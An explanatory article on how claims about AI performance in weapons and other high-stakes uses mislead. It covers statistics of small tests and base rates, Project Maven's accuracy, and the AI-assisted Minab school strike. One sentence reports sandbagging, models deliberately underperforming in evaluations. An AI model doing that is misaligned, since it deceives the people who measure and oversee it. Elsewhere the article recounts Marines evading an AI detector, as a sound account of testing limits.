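# The gap between claimed and actual AI performance in weapons and other high-stakes uses

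## What a capability claim says and how it can mislead

A capability claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a task, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage or noticing a disease before doctors do. Companies, armed forces and research laboratories regularly make such claims, usually with a score, a speed or a demonstration as evidence. Hospitals buy systems because of these claims, soldiers rely on them to tell a lorry from a missile launcher, and patients go home because a system found nothing. They all need to know how well the announced score predicts the system's performance where they will depend on it.

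A capability claim often reveals less than it seems to. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes organisations basing their decisions on "numbers that look rigorous but may offer only weak guidance about particular deployments". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, conceded much the same in a call for comments that closed in March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge.

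### Benchmarks, demonstrations and operational tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It works well for comparison because every system gets the same questions and outsiders with access can rerun the test. Whether the score means anything beyond the test depends on what social scientists, who have long had this problem with exams and questionnaires, call construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks, notes that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated in this way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which 27% of the benchmarks drew at least some of their material by convenience sampling, meaning that the makers used what was easy to get. Predictive validity matters most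 to a buyer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term for whether a score forecasts performance in deployment, which it may not do even if the benchmark gives the same result every time.

A demonstration shows a system working under conditions its presenters chose. It proves that the system can do the task, which is useful when people doubted that it could. But it does not show how often the system succeeds, because the audience does not see failed attempts or the conditions the presenters avoided.

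In an operational test, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions, whereas in a developer's test the developer's own engineers operate it in a laboratory. For weapons, the US statute, reproduced by the government's publishing service GovInfo, calls for a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but field tests are expensive, so there are few trials, and the result applies only to the version tested. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for evaluating whole AI systems, would therefore give each piece of evidence an expiry date and tie it to an exact configuration.

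Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its purpose in the place where people will use it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) complain that AI developers offer armed forces general benchmarks in place of both. They point out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. They seem right that a benchmark is not sufficient, but benchmarks still provide some information, since a model that cannot read a map in a quiz is unlikely to read one in a command post.

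### Why scores and use come apart

One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. A program that learned to pick out tanks from summer photographs may have to find them in snow, under netting. Much smaller changes can also matter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 language models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. They ran each task five times, deliberately broke some connections, renamed data fields and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most of the agents coped with the broken connections and new field names, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently.

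Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration by grouping each agent's tasks by stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its success rate, and averaging the gaps. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. But good calibration does not by itself help anyone find the wrong answers. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify which answers to check. Recent models were better than older ones at distinguishing their own successes from their failures on a customer-service benchmark, but no better on a benchmark of general research tasks.

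Confidence matters because of how people respond to it. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a pharmacist who would have queried a dose lets it pass because the software proposed it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may suit a job in which a human reviews its work but be inadequate for one in which it acts alone. Automation bias erodes that distinction, because if the reviewer stops checking, the assistant becomes an autonomous system without anyone having decided that it should.

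### The arithmetic of small tests, rare targets and long chains

Ten trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. If a system's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of ten successes is (1 − p)¹⁰. The usual convention is to rule out values of p that make this chance less than 5%, and solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26. A system that fails about one time in four would therefore still pass all ten trials about one time in twenty.

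The same equation, turned round, gives the number of clean trials that a given reliability requires. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use it to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. With c for the confidence and p for the highest failure rate one will accept, it reads

N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence this comes to 298.1, so 299 trials.

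| Reliability to show | Clean trials in a row, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Each additional nine of reliability requires about ten times as many trials, and a single failure raises the number needed from 299 to 473. Safety engineers do ask for reliability in this range. On the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce for safety equipment, the lowest grade begins at 90% and the highest lies above 99.99%. Tests of AI tend to stop well short of that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight public collections of prompts that researchers use to try to provoke harmful answers. Seven were large enough that a test with no harmful answers would rule out a 1% rate of harm, but none was large enough to rule out 0.1%. The largest had 2,100 prompts.

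Mixed results from small samples are just as imprecise. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins 2010), a handbook for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the example of a client who ran an experiment six times and had three successes. The best estimate of the success rate is 50%, but at 90% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and equally hard, which is generous. Ten flights over one field on one afternoon are closer to a single trial than to ten. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues call their own use of the formula a rule of thumb because some faces are harder to judge than others. Trials in good weather also can't set an upper limit on the failure rate in bad weather, however many are run.

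A detector's maker may quote its sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it finds, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. A buyer cannot tell from these two figures alone how many of the alarms will be right. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real cases among everything the detector examines. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, for example, fraud has a base rate of 0.1%.

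Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate screens 100,000 cases for something present in 1 of every 1,000. It finds 90 of the 100 real cases, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct. The guard or nurse who answers them will get about 55 false alarms for each true one, and may reasonably begin to ignore the detector.

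Most of the detector's alarms are false because what it detects is rare, not because it has malfunctioned. With a base rate of one in ten, the same device would be right in two thirds of its alarms. At one in a thousand, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% to be right even half the time. An overall accuracy figure hides this problem. The detector classifies 95% of cases correctly, but a device that never sounded an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly.

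If a task has five steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent, all five steps succeed 0.95⁵ of the time, or 77%. With ten such steps, the figure falls to 60%. For the five-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99% of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West raise this worry about the "kill chain", the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage, where one program's output becomes the next one's input. Independence is a simplifying assumption. The five-step chain could succeed up to 95% of the time if the steps tend to fail on the same hard cases, or as little as 75% if no two failures ever coincide. A person checking between steps can improve these rates, but only if they catch the mistakes.

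### How a true statement misleads

Anyone with the test log can expose a false statement about what happened in a test. It is harder to catch a statement that the log confirms but that still leaves an audience believing something untrue. Consider an invented announcement: "In field trials our system correctly identified 95 military vehicles, each in under two seconds." The announcement is false if the log shows 71 vehicles, but it could still mislead even if the log shows 95.

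A claim that a system found 95 vehicles may leave out the total. The system could have found 95 out of 100 or out of 400, and it could have mistakenly flagged no tractors or several hundred. The claim is true in every case, and would become false only if the developer invented a total or denied the false alarms. Even when the total is given, an average score can hide failures in particular groups or settings, which *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls "distributional concealment." For example, a result of 95 out of 100 might consist of 95 out of 95 by day and none out of five at night.

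The developer may have chosen favorable conditions, such as open ground at noon with no camouflage. The term "field trials" would still be accurate, since the trials did not take place in a simulator. Much less visible choices can also change a result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the format of a test moved the measured safety of language models by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The threshold at which a detector raises the alarm can also affect the result. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set theirs after seeing the results, and they warn that this can make reliability look better than a threshold fixed beforehand would.

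The score of 95 may also apply to only one part of the drone. Engineers may have tested the recognition software on sharp, already cropped pictures, whereas the soldier uses it with a camera, a radio link and a screen. Srivastava observes that evaluations usually report properties of a model, while a decision to deploy concerns a configured system, which includes the tools, data, permissions and safeguards around the model. If the developer writes that the "system" scored 95, readers can conclude that the complete drone did, though it would be a lie for the developer to say so outright.

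Capability claims often leave out human help. An analyst might have thrown out the blurred images before the software processed them, or settled the doubtful cases afterwards. In either case, the announcement would be false if it said the software worked "autonomously". Khlaaf and Myers West refer to a history of AI claims that conceal the part people played. Many good systems depend on human help, but a buyer who plans to do without the analyst is buying a system that nobody has tested.

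A claim can also mislead when unfavorable results go unpublished. The trial with 95 vehicles may have been the third, after two that went badly. Developers know how their models performed on internal evaluations, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they leave much of that kind of information undisclosed, so outsiders can seldom tell. Selective reporting also invalidates the statistics for trials without failures, which hold only if every attempt is counted. If a system that fails 26% of the time takes the ten-trial test twenty times, it has a 64% chance of completing at least one test without a failure. The developer could publish that real result, but it would be false to say that no other trials took place.

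The two-second figure describes speed, but an audience can easily mistake it for competence. An analyst who needs two minutes and makes half as many mistakes might or might not be the better choice, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and how long the target stays put. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, warns of a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster". The figure can be accurate even if the system's answers were wrong, and the developer has said nothing false by leaving out how its errors compare with the analyst's.

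### Honest failures and understated abilities

Engineers test unfinished systems to find faults, so a failure during development is not evidence of deception. If a programme reports no failures, its tests were probably too easy. A crash or a poor score is evidence of deceit only if somebody who knew about it claimed the opposite, so it matters what the developer had seen by the day of the announcement. A system that does worse in later use may have met conditions that neither seller nor buyer foresaw, and a developer can sincerely make a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

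Tests can also understate an ability. Some benchmarks have wrong answer keys. In the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and every agent's accuracy rose markedly once the flawed tasks were removed. The agents had been losing marks for correct work, which made an agent that was confident and right look overconfident. Models can also perform worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experiments have shown it. Small samples can mislead in either direction. Ten trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 26%, but they are also consistent with a rate of one in a million.

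## Target recognition in a US Air Force test and in Project Maven

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in Defense One, reports that the program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then switched to a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program's accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", in Simpson's words, while its confidence in its answers was 90%.

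Simpson's remarks are the only public evidence about the test. He did not say how many images the Air Force used, what it counted as a correct answer or how accurate the program was initially. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the angle may not be the only cause of the failure. No one had advertised the program as 90% accurate. That figure was the program's own confidence score, and Simpson disclosed the failure voluntarily. Air Force Times wrote in March 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", which overstates the case, since Simpson described an experiment and not a deployment. The test is also five years old. It is a useful example of how a recogniser can fail, but it doesn't show how often current ones do.

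### Why accuracy fell and confidence did not

An image recogniser takes in a grid of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. During training, developers feed it labelled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal weights, often millions of them, until pictures of missiles produce a high score for "missile" and other pictures a low one. The recogniser can come to rely on any pattern that separates the two groups. In pictures taken from the side, these patterns might be the long outline of the missile on its launcher and the row of wheels underneath.

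From overhead, the wheels are hidden and the missile looks like a narrow strip. A person who has seen a lorry only from the side can guess what it looks like from above, because people know that a lorry is a solid object. A recogniser trained only on side views usually cannot make that inference. The patterns that raised the missile score in side views are missing, and what remains may look more like a pipe or a trailer. Several missiles side by side are even harder to recognise, because the program must also determine where one ends and the next begins. Defense One quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who calls programs "brittle" when they cannot cope with conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

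The confidence score need not fall, because of how recognisers commonly calculate it. They compare the scores for the available labels with each other. With only two labels, "missile" with score m and "lorry" with score t, the formula is

confidence in "missile" = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵗ)

where e is about 2.718. Whenever m is 2.2 higher than t, the result is 90%. Nothing in the formula measures how closely the new picture resembles the training pictures. An unfamiliar view may scramble both scores, but if one of them still comes out 2.2 ahead, the program reports 90%, even when neither label fits.

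Training can also make the problem worse, because it keeps widening the gap between scores on pictures the program already gets right. Developers can correct for this by comparing the program's confidence with its accuracy on pictures kept out of training. But if those pictures came from the same sensor at the same angle, the correction holds only for that sensor and angle. Simpson did not explain how his program calculated its confidence, though what he described fits this pattern.

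Overconfidence matters most when people plan their checks around it. A hypothetical unit that believes the 90% accuracy figure would prepare its reviewers for 10 errors in every 100 detections. If the reviewers catch 80% of errors, they would miss 2. With a true accuracy of 25%, there would be 75 errors, and reviewers with the same catch rate would miss 15.

The error rate among the detections that the unit acts on rises by an even larger factor. If reviewers never reject a correct detection, they approve 92 in the first case, of which about 2% are wrong, and 40 in the second, of which 15, or 37.5%, are wrong. To let only 2 errors through in the second case, they would have to catch 73 of the 75. The catch rate might well rise, since a reviewer who has rejected most of the first twenty detections will probably become suspicious, but it might also fall if there are too many detections to examine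 properly.

### Project Maven's accuracy

Most of what the public knows about the accuracy of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book about it appeared in 2026. Kraus (2026) recounts Maven's origins in a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The Pentagon paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017. Special operators in Somalia had Maven's software by the end of that year, but they found it useless and disconnected it.

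In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson said that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off and distracted the people watching. The early models were first trained on civilian pictures of things like wedding cakes and bridal veils. In an interview with the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Texas Public Radio as *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said that these models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus.

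Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to help the operators adjust the software. During a live raid, the software detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had noticed. Manson also told NPR that it very quickly spotted a farmer crossing a field shortly before a planned American strike. The humans took about 40 seconds to notice the farmer, but they called off the strike in time. According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections in this period were wrong. That is common when targets are rare, and finding one hidden gunman may justify checking many false detections.

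In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures for how well Maven recognised objects. According to Air Force Times, which repeated the figures, Maven's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and it dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times does not define accuracy, which could mean the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were correct. It also gives no figure for the analysts in bad weather, which presumably hampers them too.

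Maven's developers thought such comparisons were unfair. Manson told The Wire China that they found accuracy hard to test, partly because they had no human baseline. They also argued that software can search far more territory than people can, and that a person can then check what it finds.

Suppose that 100 vehicles are scattered evenly over a region and that the published percentages are shares of vehicles found. Analysts with time to view a tenth of the images would find about 8 vehicles, while Maven would process all the images and find 60. This seems a good argument for using a mediocre detector, provided that somebody checks its detections. But Kraus quotes one officer describing how he approved the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The argument also doesn't support the claim, which a member of the Maven team made to Manson in a discussion of friendly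 fire, that "The machine can't be worse than a human", because on the 2024 figures it was worse by 24 percentage points.

The newer figures in Manson's reporting are low and come from particular places. Maven's algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, but when the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or less. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow, and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for assessing damage after a strike. Simpson's test had shown much the same failure. None of these figures measures Maven as it was when American forces used it to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

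### Targets that hide

Besides snow, a detector will face enemies who try to fool it. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was developing a detector to warn a squad of approaching people. Its engineers spent six days training the detector on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, they challenged the Marines to touch the sensor without being detected.

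All eight succeeded, according to Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these men looked like a person walking.

Even with eight misses out of eight, the detector's true rate of catching such tricks could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit is higher still because some of the Marines moved in pairs, so the eight misses were not all independent. The test's age is a more important limitation. Scharre cautioned that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone now, and an engineer could fix this weakness by adding somersaults and boxes to the training data. However, the Marines needed only a day to find their tricks, and they could presumably have found others.

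Camouflage still hinders target recognition in combat. In the 2026 Military Times article that Air Force Times carried, Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". This is a manufacturer's estimate, not a measurement, though manufacturers usually have an interest in reporting better performance. Matviyuk thinks the technique works well in large offensives, when targets are in the open.

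### Smaller computers

A drone that loses its radio link to jamming has to recognise targets with its onboard computer, and a bigger computer adds weight and drains the battery faster. Because of these limits, the best object detectors for small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*.

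This figure appears to come from Sapkota and Karkee's *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a survey of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. In the survey's latest version, the smallest model of the newest generation scores 42.3 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and the largest scores 60.4. The scores differ by 18 points, or 30% of the larger score. Scores also depend on how tightly a model draws a box around each object, so 42.3 does not mean that 42.3% of the model's answers are right. The small model has about 3 million adjustable weights and the large one about 72 million.

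Both scores come from tests on the same ordinary photographs, not from drone flights, and Sapkota and Karkee call the results preliminary until independent testers confirm them. The 30% is therefore the loss from shrinking the model, before any effect from rain, vibration or a dirty lens. The loss might be smaller on a narrow task, since a drone that only has to recognise four kinds of vehicle doesn't need a model that can also recognise animals and household objects.

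Small computers can still help drones navigate. Steckler cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, although the strikes remain imprecise. But steering towards a target that a pilot has already selected is easier than recognising one. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing. She partly blamed late deliveries and manufacturers who preferred their own software, so the drones' small computers are only part of the explanation.

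### Whether better data solves it

Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on using AI to detect targets. He blamed the failure on the people who had prepared the program, saying "we fed it the wrong training data". Maven's experience in Ukraine supports his view. The military gathered more satellite pictures, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores then began to recover, though she gave no final figure. Retraining took time, however, and an army that uses AI for its speed needs it most in the first days of a war.

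Suitable training images are also hard to get. A carmaker can film pedestrians from every side, but armed forces cannot film Chinese and Russian missile launchers at will. They hold many images from the angles that were useful in past wars and few from others. Even the imagery they have may be unusable. Maven's team inherited several years of drone video that it could not integrate with current systems, and the military volunteers who first labelled its images were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on them. Labelling is now a large business, and one Pentagon agency has offered a $700 million contract for it. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Maj. Gen. Michele Edmondson said at a later conference that the Air Force still struggled to combine and share its data.

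Synthetic images, which software generates from real ones, can fill some of the gaps. Once engineers have an accurate computer model of a launcher, they can render it from any angle and in any weather. But they need good pictures of the real launcher to build the model, and they can't render a disguise that nobody has thought of. A recogniser may also learn quirks of the rendered images, such as surfaces that are too clean. Engineers can check for this only by testing it on real pictures, which are scarce.

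So far, more data has not been enough to make target recognition accurate at sea. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 officials showed Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that a Maven algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy still falls short of what anyone would want. On a drone boat with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking, and a second camera would probably help more with that problem than additional images of ships.

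## AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war and the strike on the Minab school

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. By then the recognition algorithms were one part of the Maven Smart System, a program that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon to use in choosing and planning strikes. Officials mostly praise this system for its speed. On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

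### What the speed figures measure

The best-known claim about Maven Smart System is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) attributes this result to the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022 and takes the figure of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes an assessment that instead places the result in the corps's 2023 and 2024 exercises. According to that assessment, about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The quoted passage does not define performance or compare the two teams' mistakes.

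A saving on this scale is plausible, because much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A program that gathers the data automatically could save most of those hours while leaving the judgements to people.

Steckler recounts another set of figures from Manson's book. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the Pentagon's satellite imagery, said that image recognition had raised the number of targets processed per day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, had raised it to 5,000. The official was anonymous, belonged to the agency that produced Maven's recognition models, and apparently did not explain what counts as processing a target.

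American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites the White House's count of more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Staff can process more targets than their aircraft and missiles can hit, so these strike counts don't refute the figure of 5,000, but no public evidence from the war confirms it either.

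All of these figures measure speed, and they would be the same if some of the targets were wrong. People who quote them often also make claims about quality. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, said AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people validate the software's labels, but gives no error rates.

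The limited evidence on targeting quality is not encouraging. The White House claimed that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, but The New York Times and other outlets reported destroyed civilian buildings. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Rising deaths would not prove that Maven made targeting worse, since they also depend on the number and location of strikes. The share of struck targets that were misidentified would help show whether it did, but the Pentagon has not published that figure.

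### How the system works and where people decide

Centcom's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted communications. Recognition software searches the images and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a person is supposed to confirm or reject the label. The results appear on one map with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians.

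After selecting a target, the user gets a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this sequence used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

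Claude mainly handles text. It summarises documents, and Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Manson told Bateman that the language models speed up decisions but do not find targets in images. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it helps to identify points of interest. Other reports describe a larger role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude sorted a list that people had already compiled.

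Much of the target list was old. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that recognition software mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, whereas the military chooses fixed sites in advance. Centcom keeps a list of fixed sites that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Human reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Specialists can also check the underlying intelligence in an optional procedure called target vetting. A commander then decides whether to strike.

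The compound in Minab would have been one of these fixed sites. The error was probably in a written record rather than in Maven's image recognition, so the system's recognition accuracy, about 60% in the Pentagon's 2024 figures, is mostly irrelevant to this case.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite pictures that show the school and the base as one compound in 2013, and by 2016 a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. A 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

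Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but much of this article summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. The headline overstates what the officials said. Bloomberg's sources described AI as one of several causes, and the Pentagon has published no finding that blames AI.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors criticised the system in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. One reason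 may be that the entry described a naval site, and The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The New York Times also reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall and the playground had appeared, so its age does not fully explain the mistake. A careful reviewer might have caught the mistake using that imagery, at least with an earlier picture for comparison.

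Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile cut the military's civilian-harm teams by about 90%. These teams worked with commanders on target planning and helped draw up "no strike" lists, which covered schools and religious sites (Michigan Public, 2026). The Intercept (2026) cites Cooper as saying that Centcom's team fell from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that Centcom refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign, but Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike.

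Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the military added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them. Three people told CNN that the target-development platform contained warnings about badly outdated intelligence on Iranian sites. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, according to KEYT, a local station that carries CNN's reporting. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

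Maven then put the compound on its list of recommended targets for the first day, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Bloomberg's sources said some Centcom staff trusted the recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Centcom reviewed its targets before the campaign. It is unknown whether anyone requested the optional vetting, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a war would be unthinkable.

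People approved the strike, and two cruise missiles hit the school at around 10:45 a.m. local time. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had carried out the strike.

### The death toll and the unpublished findings

A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead in the Minab school strike, including 123 children. A separate UN communication in July 2026 cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not call this a final count. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, 182 in total. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and in May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180. The monitoring group Airwars has spent months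 building a public record of the victims' names and ages. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that more than 100 schoolchildren were killed.

Some of the higher figures may share a source, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. The UN mission's count is the most detailed official one from outside the two governments. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

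The Pentagon had not released its own findings on the strike by late October 2026. Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", and lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Representative Jason Crow then asked Hegseth for a publication date by 26 October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had announced no release date, according to EconoTimes.

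Without the findings, every detailed account of the strike relies on unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or to deflect blame from it.

### Did the AI fail?

Bloomberg's reporting is the best evidence for blaming the software. Maven recommended a school as a target and did not flag that the intelligence on the site was old and inconsistent, although some Centcom staff expected it to do so. Palantir later added a function for finding such problems, which suggests that the system previously lacked one or had one that worked badly.

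But "recommended" could mean several things. Maven might have misclassified the compound as military using fresh evidence, which would be a failure of recognition or reasoning. It might also have taken a database entry already marked "Revolutionary Guard facility" and ranked it highly, which would be correct processing of a false record. Bloomberg's account, as others have summarised it, fits the second possibility better, but only Maven's logs could confirm which happened.

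Claude's role is even less certain. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes, based on reporting by The New York Times, that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions. The public evidence doesn't show that a language model invented a target or misread a document about the school.

Staff who expected Maven to detect stale intelligence were relying on an ability that nobody is known to have claimed for it. But officials had said that Maven draws on nearly every source and puts everything in one picture, so a user might reasonably have assumed that it would detect disagreements between sources. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the authoritative target database. Maven could not compare the analyst's note with the target record if it received only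 one of them.

### Did it work correctly on bad data?

Early official accounts favoured this explanation. Klare reports that Centcom's preliminary assessment blamed intelligence maps that did not show the school's conversion to civilian use, and that officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The officials called it "human error in wartime". The Los Angeles Times's account of the lost note and the unconnected databases supports these accounts.

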